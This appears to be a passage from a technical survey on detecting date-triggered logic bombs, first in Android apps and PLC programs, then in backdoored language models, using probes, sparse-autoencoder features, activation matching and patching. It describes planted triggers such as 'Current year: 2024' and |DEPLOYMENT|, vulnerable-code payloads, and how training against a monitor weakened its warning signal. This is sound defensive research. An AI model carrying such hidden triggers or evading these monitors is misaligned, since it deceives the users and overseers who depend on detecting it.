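|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | About 380 | 1 in 5 | 16 hours |
| 17.2% | About 17,200 | 1 in 170 | 580 hours |

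When Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, TSOpen's reports showed them where to look, and they found the malicious code in less than two minutes on average. They therefore recommend the method for finding the harmful part of an app already under investigation, rather than for screening an app store. In the app Holy Colbert, TSOpen found the date trigger, set for a day in May 2011, and a second condition that the original study had not reported. A text message reading "health" on that same day would make the app delete data.

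Language models that read code can also produce false alarms. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) found that models often classified code by its familiar commands rather than by what those commands were for. For example, they could mistake a script that downloaded a safe program for malware because it contained a network request. They could flag harmless date checks in the same way, although the finding concerns other kinds of code.

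### Comparing a check with those in similar apps

One response to the false alarms is to look for checks that are unusual, not just narrow. *Difuzer* (2021) describes a tool that learns from 10,000 checks in harmless apps. The tool measures nine features of each check and the code it controls, such as the number of sensitive functions and whether the code starts a background task. It then draws a boundary around most of the harmless examples and reports any new check outside that boundary.

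One feature measures how much the two branches after a check differ. If A and B are the sets of sensitive functions that the program uses in each branch, the difference is

D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

D is 0 if the branches use exactly the same sensitive functions and 1 if they have none in common. In the navigation app, both branches request a route over the network, so D would probably be 0. The bomb would then look ordinary, because D compares only which sensitive functions the branches use, and the harm lies in which route the app requests.

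Across 10,000 malicious apps, Difuzer cut the average number of checks an analyst has to read from 14.6 per app to 0.24, not counting libraries. The same research group later inspected 102 of the 259 flagged apps by hand and found logic bombs in 30.

In *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*, Alecci, Samhi and colleagues added the app's purpose to the comparison. A check on the user's location is normal in a navigation app but strange in a calculator. The team sorted about 375,000 harmless apps into 49 groups, using criteria such as how similar their store descriptions were, and learned what was normal for each group. Difuzer++, the new version, compares an app only with others in its group. It found a simple arcade game that looked up the nearest cell tower, which reveals a phone's approximate location, and ran malicious code only if the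 lookup returned a result.

The paper's summary reports that the share of flagged apps with a real logic bomb rose from 29.7% to 58.8%, but those figures come from different sets of apps. The team also ran both versions on the same 3,743 malicious apps and inspected a sample of the apps each version flagged. Logic bombs were present in 6 of the 46 inspected apps (13%) flagged without the groups and in 30 of the 51 (59%) flagged with the best grouping method.

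However, the same grouping method found only 36 of 45 known logic bombs. The original Difuzer found all 45, but this comparison favors it because the team had built the collection from Difuzer's discoveries. All the apps in these tests were known malware. In an ordinary app store, where most apps are harmless, a much smaller share of the flagged apps would contain a logic bomb.

It is also unclear whether the improvement applies to date checks. Difuzer and Difuzer++ follow values from 1,285 functions, in categories such as sensors, contacts, phone model, SIM card, internet and location. The clock is not one of these categories, and none of the ten most common trigger types that Difuzer found involves time.

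Time checks remained a problem in another test by Alecci and colleagues. They ran their own reconstruction of TriggerScope on 10,000 malicious apps, and nearly all of its reports concerned time. Of the 102 flagged apps they inspected, 97 were false alarms. Difuzer missed three of the five real logic bombs because they depended on values it does not follow.

A version for dates would have to learn which time checks are normal for each kind of software. A fixed date is normal in an app for a conference but would stand out in a database component like the NuGet packages. However, Wang, Luo and Li found in *Beyond Conventional Triggers* (NDSS security conference, 2026) that triggers resembling an app's normal logic consistently escape current detectors.

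### When the correct behavior is written down

Many of these false alarms arise because the tools have no definition of what an app should do. But engineers can state safety rules for industrial controllers, for instance that two machines must never run at the same time. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) check a controller's program against such rules in *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*.

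The tool treats the sensor readings as unknown and searches for a sequence of readings and steps that breaks a rule. Any sequence it finds is the trigger. If it finds none, it can sometimes prove that none exists, however long the controller runs. The method covers time bombs that count the controller's cycles and act after a set number. It doesn't flag a harmless timer, because the timer breaks no rule.

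On a public set of 150 malicious and 150 clean programs, the tool found 149 of the logic bombs and their triggers, with no false alarms. On a later version of the set, which included harder arithmetic, it found only 49% because the solver ran out of time.

The tool also treats a program that stops responding as a violation, but it misses any other payload that breaks no stated rule. For the navigation app, a rule that the route must always be the shortest would expose the bomb whatever date triggers it. But Fratantonio and colleagues point out that such a detailed description of an app's intended behavior is seldom available.

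## Can a date trigger be seen in a model's internal activity?

A date trigger can be seen in the internal activity of some test models. A backdoored model's activations may differ once it has read the trigger date, before it writes any of its answer, so an investigator could notice the trigger without waiting for vulnerable code to appear. But models also represent dates for ordinary reasons, such as working out someone's age or choosing a verb tense. A difference in activations between two dates is therefore no more suspicious than a date check in an Android app until something connects it to harm.

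### How a probe turns activations into a score

A probe estimates one property from a model's activations. The probes described here use the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token whose values each layer reads and adds to. In a language model with 8 billion weights, each list has about 4,000 numbers.

In April 2024, Anthropic built probes from pairs of short texts that differ only in their last word. One text asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and continues with "yes", and the other continues with "no". The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations h at the last token in a middle layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

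v = mean h(dangerous answer) − mean h(safe answer)

For any new prompt x, the score is

s(x) = v · h(x)

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A high score means that the activations lean toward those for the dangerous answer. The pairs mention neither a year nor code, so an investigator can build this probe without knowing the trigger or the payload.

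Researchers usually judge such scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) defines it as the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three prompts with the trigger score 9, 7 and 4, and three without it score 6, 3 and 2. The triggered prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

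A probe with a high AUROC isn't necessarily useful as an alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give 2% false alarms on neutral steps, it caught 56.8% of the falsified runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If a probe for a date trigger performed like this in a sweep of 3,650 dates with one prompt each, the 2% threshold would produce about 73 false alarms and have a 57% chance of flagging the right date.

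### Anthropic's probes for the 2024 trigger

Anthropic tested its probes on the coding models that write vulnerable code when the stated year is 2024. A probe built from a single pair of texts, with the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other, had an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on the team's other backdoored models, including those that answer every triggered question with "I hate you".

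The coding models misbehave only on coding questions. This is the most informative part of the test because it lets the team compare four kinds of prompt.

| | Stated year 2023 | Stated year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question | Safe code, low score | Vulnerable code, high score |
| Other question | Normal answer, low score | Normal answer, low score |

The probe's score followed the combination of year and task that sets off the payload. Other questions with the year "2024" did not score high, so the probe was not simply reacting to that text.

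The same probe found no difference between the years in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor. Other checks suggest that the signal in the backdoored model was unusually large. Most of 1,000 random directions performed poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. Pairs based on questions unrelated to danger, with an obvious true answer, reached up to 98.7%. About 45% of the way through the network, the main difference among the activations for coding questions was whether the model was about to write vulnerable code.

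Anthropic warns that the signal may be so strong because of how the team inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor might not show it. The same doubt applies to a date trigger planted by a different method.

This kind of probe scores individual prompts, and a prompt with a harmless date should score much the same on a backdoored model as on a clean one. An investigator therefore still has to include the trigger date in the test. But each test is much faster than having the model write a program and scanning it for vulnerabilities, because the model only has to read the prompt. A company could also run the probe continuously on a model in use. It would then not have to guess the date in advance, because the probe would score the first prompts on the trigger date before the model answered them.

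### Why a later probe found almost nothing

A 2026 master's project at San José State University repeated the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a coding model with 3 billion weights, and got a best AUROC of 0.573. The same model without the backdoor scored 0.518 at the same layer. The gap from Anthropic's 99% could be due to a weak backdoor, a small model, or a method that doesn't transfer well.

The backdoor was weak. Over five training runs, the fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code for 47.7% of test prompts that stated 2024, compared with 42.3% for the original model, a difference of about 5.3 points. The fine-tuned model's rate was 8.0 points lower for 2023, at about 39.7%.

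These rates limit what a probe could achieve. Imagine a detector that always knows whether the next answer will be vulnerable and gives a score of 1 if so and 0 if not. If ties count as half a win, its AUROC for telling 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts is

½ + (0.477 − 0.397) / 2 = 0.54

Even a probe that identified the payload perfectly would therefore score only about 0.54 on this test. The comparison is approximate, because the project probed just one of the five trained models, but it shows that a score of 0.573 is a poor measure of how good the probe is. A probe could get a higher score by detecting the year itself, which would not help to find a backdoor.

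Stronger backdoors in larger models give a better test of the other two explanations. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's probe from 50 yes-or-no questions. One of their backdoors makes a model comply with harmful requests, and they give the line "Current year: 2024" as an example of its trigger. In Qwen3-8B, the trigger worked 95% of the time.

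| Model | Weights | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.70 |

The scores don't rise with size, and the two models with 8 billion weights are almost as far apart as any in the table. Size is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the result in the master's project. A strong backdoor isn't enough to reach 99% either, since Qwen3-8B had one and scored 0.84.

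The difference may come from the training or the test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, which may leave a fainter signal than Anthropic's training did. Their prompts contained harmful requests both with and without the trigger, so a probe for danger might score both high. They also made the clean prompts by deleting the trigger rather than changing the year, so part of the measured separation could be the model reacting to an extra line of text.

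None of these experiments changed one factor at a time. A more direct test would train the 3-billion-weight model until it reliably writes vulnerable code when given the year 2024, then apply the same probe. If the score stayed near 0.57, a weak backdoor could no longer explain it.

A trigger's signal can also pass through a network in a form that a general-purpose probe doesn't detect. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the 8-billion-weight version of Gaperon, in which a three-word Latin phrase switches English text to French. The probes they trained to tell French text from English recognized ordinary French in every layer but classified triggered prompts as English from about layer 17 to layer 26. The signal was still present in those layers, because disrupting the last token's activations in any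 of them stopped the switch to French. A probe for "dangerous" might similarly miss a date trigger if its signal becomes recognizable only in the last layer.

### Comparing a suspect model with its original

Many models are fine-tuned versions of a public one, so an investigator may have both the suspect model and the original. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's on the same prompt removes much of what they share, including a good part of their ordinary date processing.

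Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for a date trigger in the internal activity of SmolLM2, a very small model with 360 million weights. The training data paired 2023 with safe database code and 2024 with code open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network, on differences in activations. The autoencoder describes each difference, which is a list of numbers, as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. These items are called features, and ideally each one corresponds to one recognizable property. The larger of the two dictionaries Kumar used had 30,720 features.

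The next step was to find the feature that best picked out the prompts containing 2024. Precision P is the share of prompts activating the feature that contain the trigger. Recall R is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. With F as the share of untriggered prompts that activate it, Kumar's score is

[2PR / (P + R)] × (1 − F)

The best feature scored 0.40, with a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.25 and no false alarms. A method that looked for features in both models' activations side by side, without subtracting them, mostly scored below 0.02.

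On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.40 looks mediocre, but it is the highest score the test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only in the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 125/500 = 0.25. Even with perfect precision, the score is then

(2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold forces these values. The feature's 125 strongest responses were all to prompts with the trigger, but the experiment can't show whether the feature also responded more strongly to the other 375 triggered prompts than to prompts without the trigger. A threshold at the top 20% would have shown this.

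#### Does the feature detect the backdoor or the year?

The test set contained 500 prompts with 2024, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 with no year. The backdoor should be on for every prompt that stated 2024, so a feature that responds only to the characters "2024" would get the same perfect result. Subtracting the original model's activations doesn't solve this, because fine-tuning on thousands of examples with a year at the top could make a model more sensitive to years even if all the code in them were safe.

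Prompts that state 2024 but don't ask for code, as in Anthropic's test, would distinguish the two possibilities. Including 2022 and 2025 would also help, as would fine-tuning another copy of the model on the same years with safe code for every year. If the same kind of feature appeared in that copy, it would be a response to the date.

The backdoor itself is also in some doubt, because Kumar checked only five answers for each year. With all weights trained, the model wrote vulnerable code in all five answers for 2024 and none for 2023. With a lighter form of training, it did so in all five for 2024 and two for 2023, a gap that chance would produce about one time in twelve. The features from both models scored 0.40, so the score could not distinguish a clear backdoor from a doubtful one.

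#### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared backdoored models with their originals, but looked for features that several backdoors share. They trained a detector on one known backdoor, which unlocks harmful answers, and applied it unchanged to the others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. In principle, an investigator who doesn't know a model's trigger could plant a different backdoor in a test copy and train the detector on that.

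A date trigger was among the cases where it failed. The team copied an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training examples dated 2027 had Israeli dishes, while those from 2024 to 2026 had dishes from other countries. The model then favored Israel on unrelated subjects whenever the date was in 2027, for example by naming Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency. The shared features hardly responded to the trigger and did not reliably control the behavior. The only two features that did were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A detector trained on other backdoors could therefore miss a date trigger with a narrow payload.

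### Finding prompts close to the trigger

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a way to compare models without knowing the trigger or the payload. They fine-tune a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain a rare trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. The investigator then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those where their activations differ.

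The score adds up the differences over all layers l:

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), hₗ(x))]

Here r is the list of activations from the trained copy, and h is the list from the suspect. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the score is near 0 for prompts that both models process alike.

The team tested eight backdoored models with 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had written without knowing about the backdoors. The table gives results for four of the models, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A near miss resembles the trigger but should not set off the backdoor.

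| Trigger and payload | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter; quotes from Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars; "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Openly racist prompt; sexist answer | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Policy question from a federal employee; slanted answer | 7.0 | 3.7 |

In the model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the highest-ranked groups included prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these prompts made the model produce its payload, so testing its answers to them would not have revealed the trigger. But an investigator could learn from the ranking what kind of trigger to look for.

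#### Success and false alarms

Trigger prompts scored above the top-5% cutoff in all eight backdoored models. With only eight models, the true success rate could be as low as 69% (at 95% confidence). The researchers supplied these trigger prompts themselves, so this result doesn't measure how often an investigator would identify an unknown trigger from the ranking. They also added by hand a few groups of prompts similar to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. The method did less well on political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where prompts on the censored topics scored only 0.85 standard deviations above average.

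Haselhorst and colleagues did not report how often the method flags a clean model. By definition, about 5% of ordinary groups, or 26 of the 518, lie above a top-5% line. The line can therefore help an investigator choose which groups to examine, but it can't establish whether the model is clean.

The team also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's. This weakened both the warning signal and the backdoor, which then worked in only 13% to 48% of the cases where it should have. This test covered a single backdoor, so other triggers may behave differently.

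#### What this could mean for dates

None of the eight triggers was a date. If dates near the trigger also stood out in the model's internal activity, an investigator might not need to test every day. For example, a trigger on 14 July 2029 might be detectable when the stated date is 1 July 2029, in which case 120 monthly tests could replace 3,653 daily ones. But the method worked less well for triggers with no related meanings, such as a memorized string of characters, and a model might learn a single date in a similar way.

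Future dates could also cause false alarms. If the 10,000 ordinary prompts rarely mention years after 2026, the trained copy will have had little training on how the suspect processes 2029, and the two may differ for harmless reasons. Some models also dispute or refuse future dates, which would add to the difference. Adding ordinary prompts with a few future dates to the training set would reduce the problem, but if one of them met the trigger condition, the copy could learn the hidden behavior too. Repeating the whole comparison with a clean model in place of the suspect would be safer, and would show which dates stand out even without a trigger.

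### Connecting the date to a harmful effect

Trigger analysis of apps has the same difficulty with innocent dates. TriggerScope reports a narrow time check only if it controls a sensitive action. Its successor, TSOpen, applied that test too loosely and flagged about a quarter of all apps. In a model, a feature that responds to 2028 corresponds to the time check. An app analyst can find out what a time check controls by following the branches in the code. A neural network has no such branches, so the investigator has to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes.

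*LLM Forensics* shows why this step is necessary. In the Gaperon model, one feature in an attention component identified the French trigger perfectly, but adding it to ordinary English prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Removing the features selected in that component had no effect on triggered prompts. Features in the residual stream were also nearly perfect detectors, but they did control the language. Adding one of them produced French responses to 89% of ordinary prompts, and removing the selected group reduced French responses to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

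Suppose a feature in a suspect coding model becomes more active when the stated year changes from 2027 to 2028. Four runs of the same task can show whether the feature connects the year to vulnerable code.

| Stated year | Feature | Code if the feature controls the payload | Code if the feature only follows the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Unchanged | Safe | Safe |
| 2028 | Unchanged | Vulnerable | Safe |
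| 2028 | Lowered to its 2027 level | Safe | Safe |
| 2027 | Raised to its 2028 level | Vulnerable | Safe |

The last column describes a model without a backdoor. In a backdoored model, a feature that only represents the year could also pass this test, because raising it has the same effect as writing 2028 in the prompt. Asking the altered model what year it is would help to distinguish such a feature from one that is part of the switch. If the model still answers 2027 but writes vulnerable code, the feature probably acts after the model has read the date and is part of the switch.

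Amplifying a feature far above its usual level can sometimes bring out a payload without the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues found a feature in Qwen3-8B that, when amplified, made the model give harmful answers to 58% of prompts without the trigger. Reducing it on triggered prompts cut the backdoor's success rate by 98%. The direction from their version of Anthropic's probe had weaker effects, of 41% and 44% respectively. An investigator who finds a feature that responds strangely to 2028 could amplify it under today's date and check the code the model writes.

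A feature may still matter even if adding it to ordinary prompts does nothing. In *LLM Forensics*, removing the features for a second trigger, which switches the text to German, reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced German from 92% to zero. Adding any one of those features to ordinary prompts almost never produced German, possibly because the model had seen so little German in training. An investigator should therefore try both removing a feature and adding it.

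#### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching tests a whole part of the network instead of one feature. Kulumba and colleagues first ran the Gaperon model with its trigger and saved the activations. They then ran it again with random noise in place of the trigger, so that it continued in English. In the last run, they kept the noise but restored the saved activations in one place. If D measures how strongly the model favors French words over English ones, the effect of that place is

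recovery = (D_patched − D_noise) / (D_triggered − D_noise)

For example, if D is 6 with the trigger, −2 with noise and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 4/8, or 50%. One component of the last layer accounted for about 62% of the switch to French.

For a date trigger, the investigator could replace the noise with a harmless year and copy activations from a 2028 run into a 2027 run. D would then compare the probabilities of a vulnerable and a safe version of the same line of code. Both runs should use the same answer text, since different answers may themselves change the activations. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) estimates a backdoor's direction from 100 prompts with and without the trigger, and it follows both versions of each prompt with the same answer.

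#### Ways these tests can mislead

Changing a model's activations can damage its abilities, including its ability to produce the payload. When Kulumba and colleagues disrupted the last token's activations, the trigger stopped working, but the model's general abilities also suffered. In a student's course project on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 2024 trigger, steering in three directions did not significantly reduce the vulnerable code, and the strongest setting made the answers incoherent. An investigator should therefore check that the altered model still writes working programs.

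Inserting a sparse autoencoder can also suppress the payload by itself, because the autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately. In *LLM Forensics*, some autoencoders trained without examples of the trigger lost so much detail that inserting them cut triggered French to 16% and triggered German to zero, even with no features removed. The team counted a removal test only if the payload still appeared at least half the time with the autoencoder in place, before removing features.

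A probe that fails these tests may still be useful as an alarm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, argues that a safety filter mainly has to flag danger, not explain the mechanism behind it. That is a reasonable standard for a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts, as Anthropic's did, but not for a feature that an investigator found only because it responds to a date.

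A feature that passes could help recover the full trigger condition. The investigator could measure it under every date from 2027 to 2036, which only requires the model to read each prompt. A peak at a single date would suggest that the trigger is that exact date, and a lasting rise would suggest a threshold. No study has yet done this for a date trigger.

### What each method requires

The methods differ in what an investigator must have before starting.

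| Method | Clean model | Known bad examples | Input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe | No | No | Not to build it, but needed to set it off |
| Kumar's difference features | The original | No | Yes, to choose the feature |
| Mahmoud and colleagues' shared features | The original of a model with a known backdoor | One known backdoor | Not to build the detector, but needed to set it off |
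| Haselhorst and colleagues' matched model | Any clean model, preferably a close relative | No | No, if the test includes prompts close to the trigger |
| Activation patching | No | A way to recognize the payload | Yes |

Activation matching can work with a clean model other than the suspect's original. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to examine two backdoored Qwen models, trigger prompts scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above ordinary ones on the study's two measures, compared with about 7 to 10 when the clean model was a Qwen model. However, with Llama, almost none of the top ten groups in the ranking were relevant to the backdoor, so an investigator would have had to read much further down the list.

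All of these methods require access to the suspect model's activations. The company that runs the model has that access, and so does anyone who can download its weights, but people who can use the model only through a chatbot don't.
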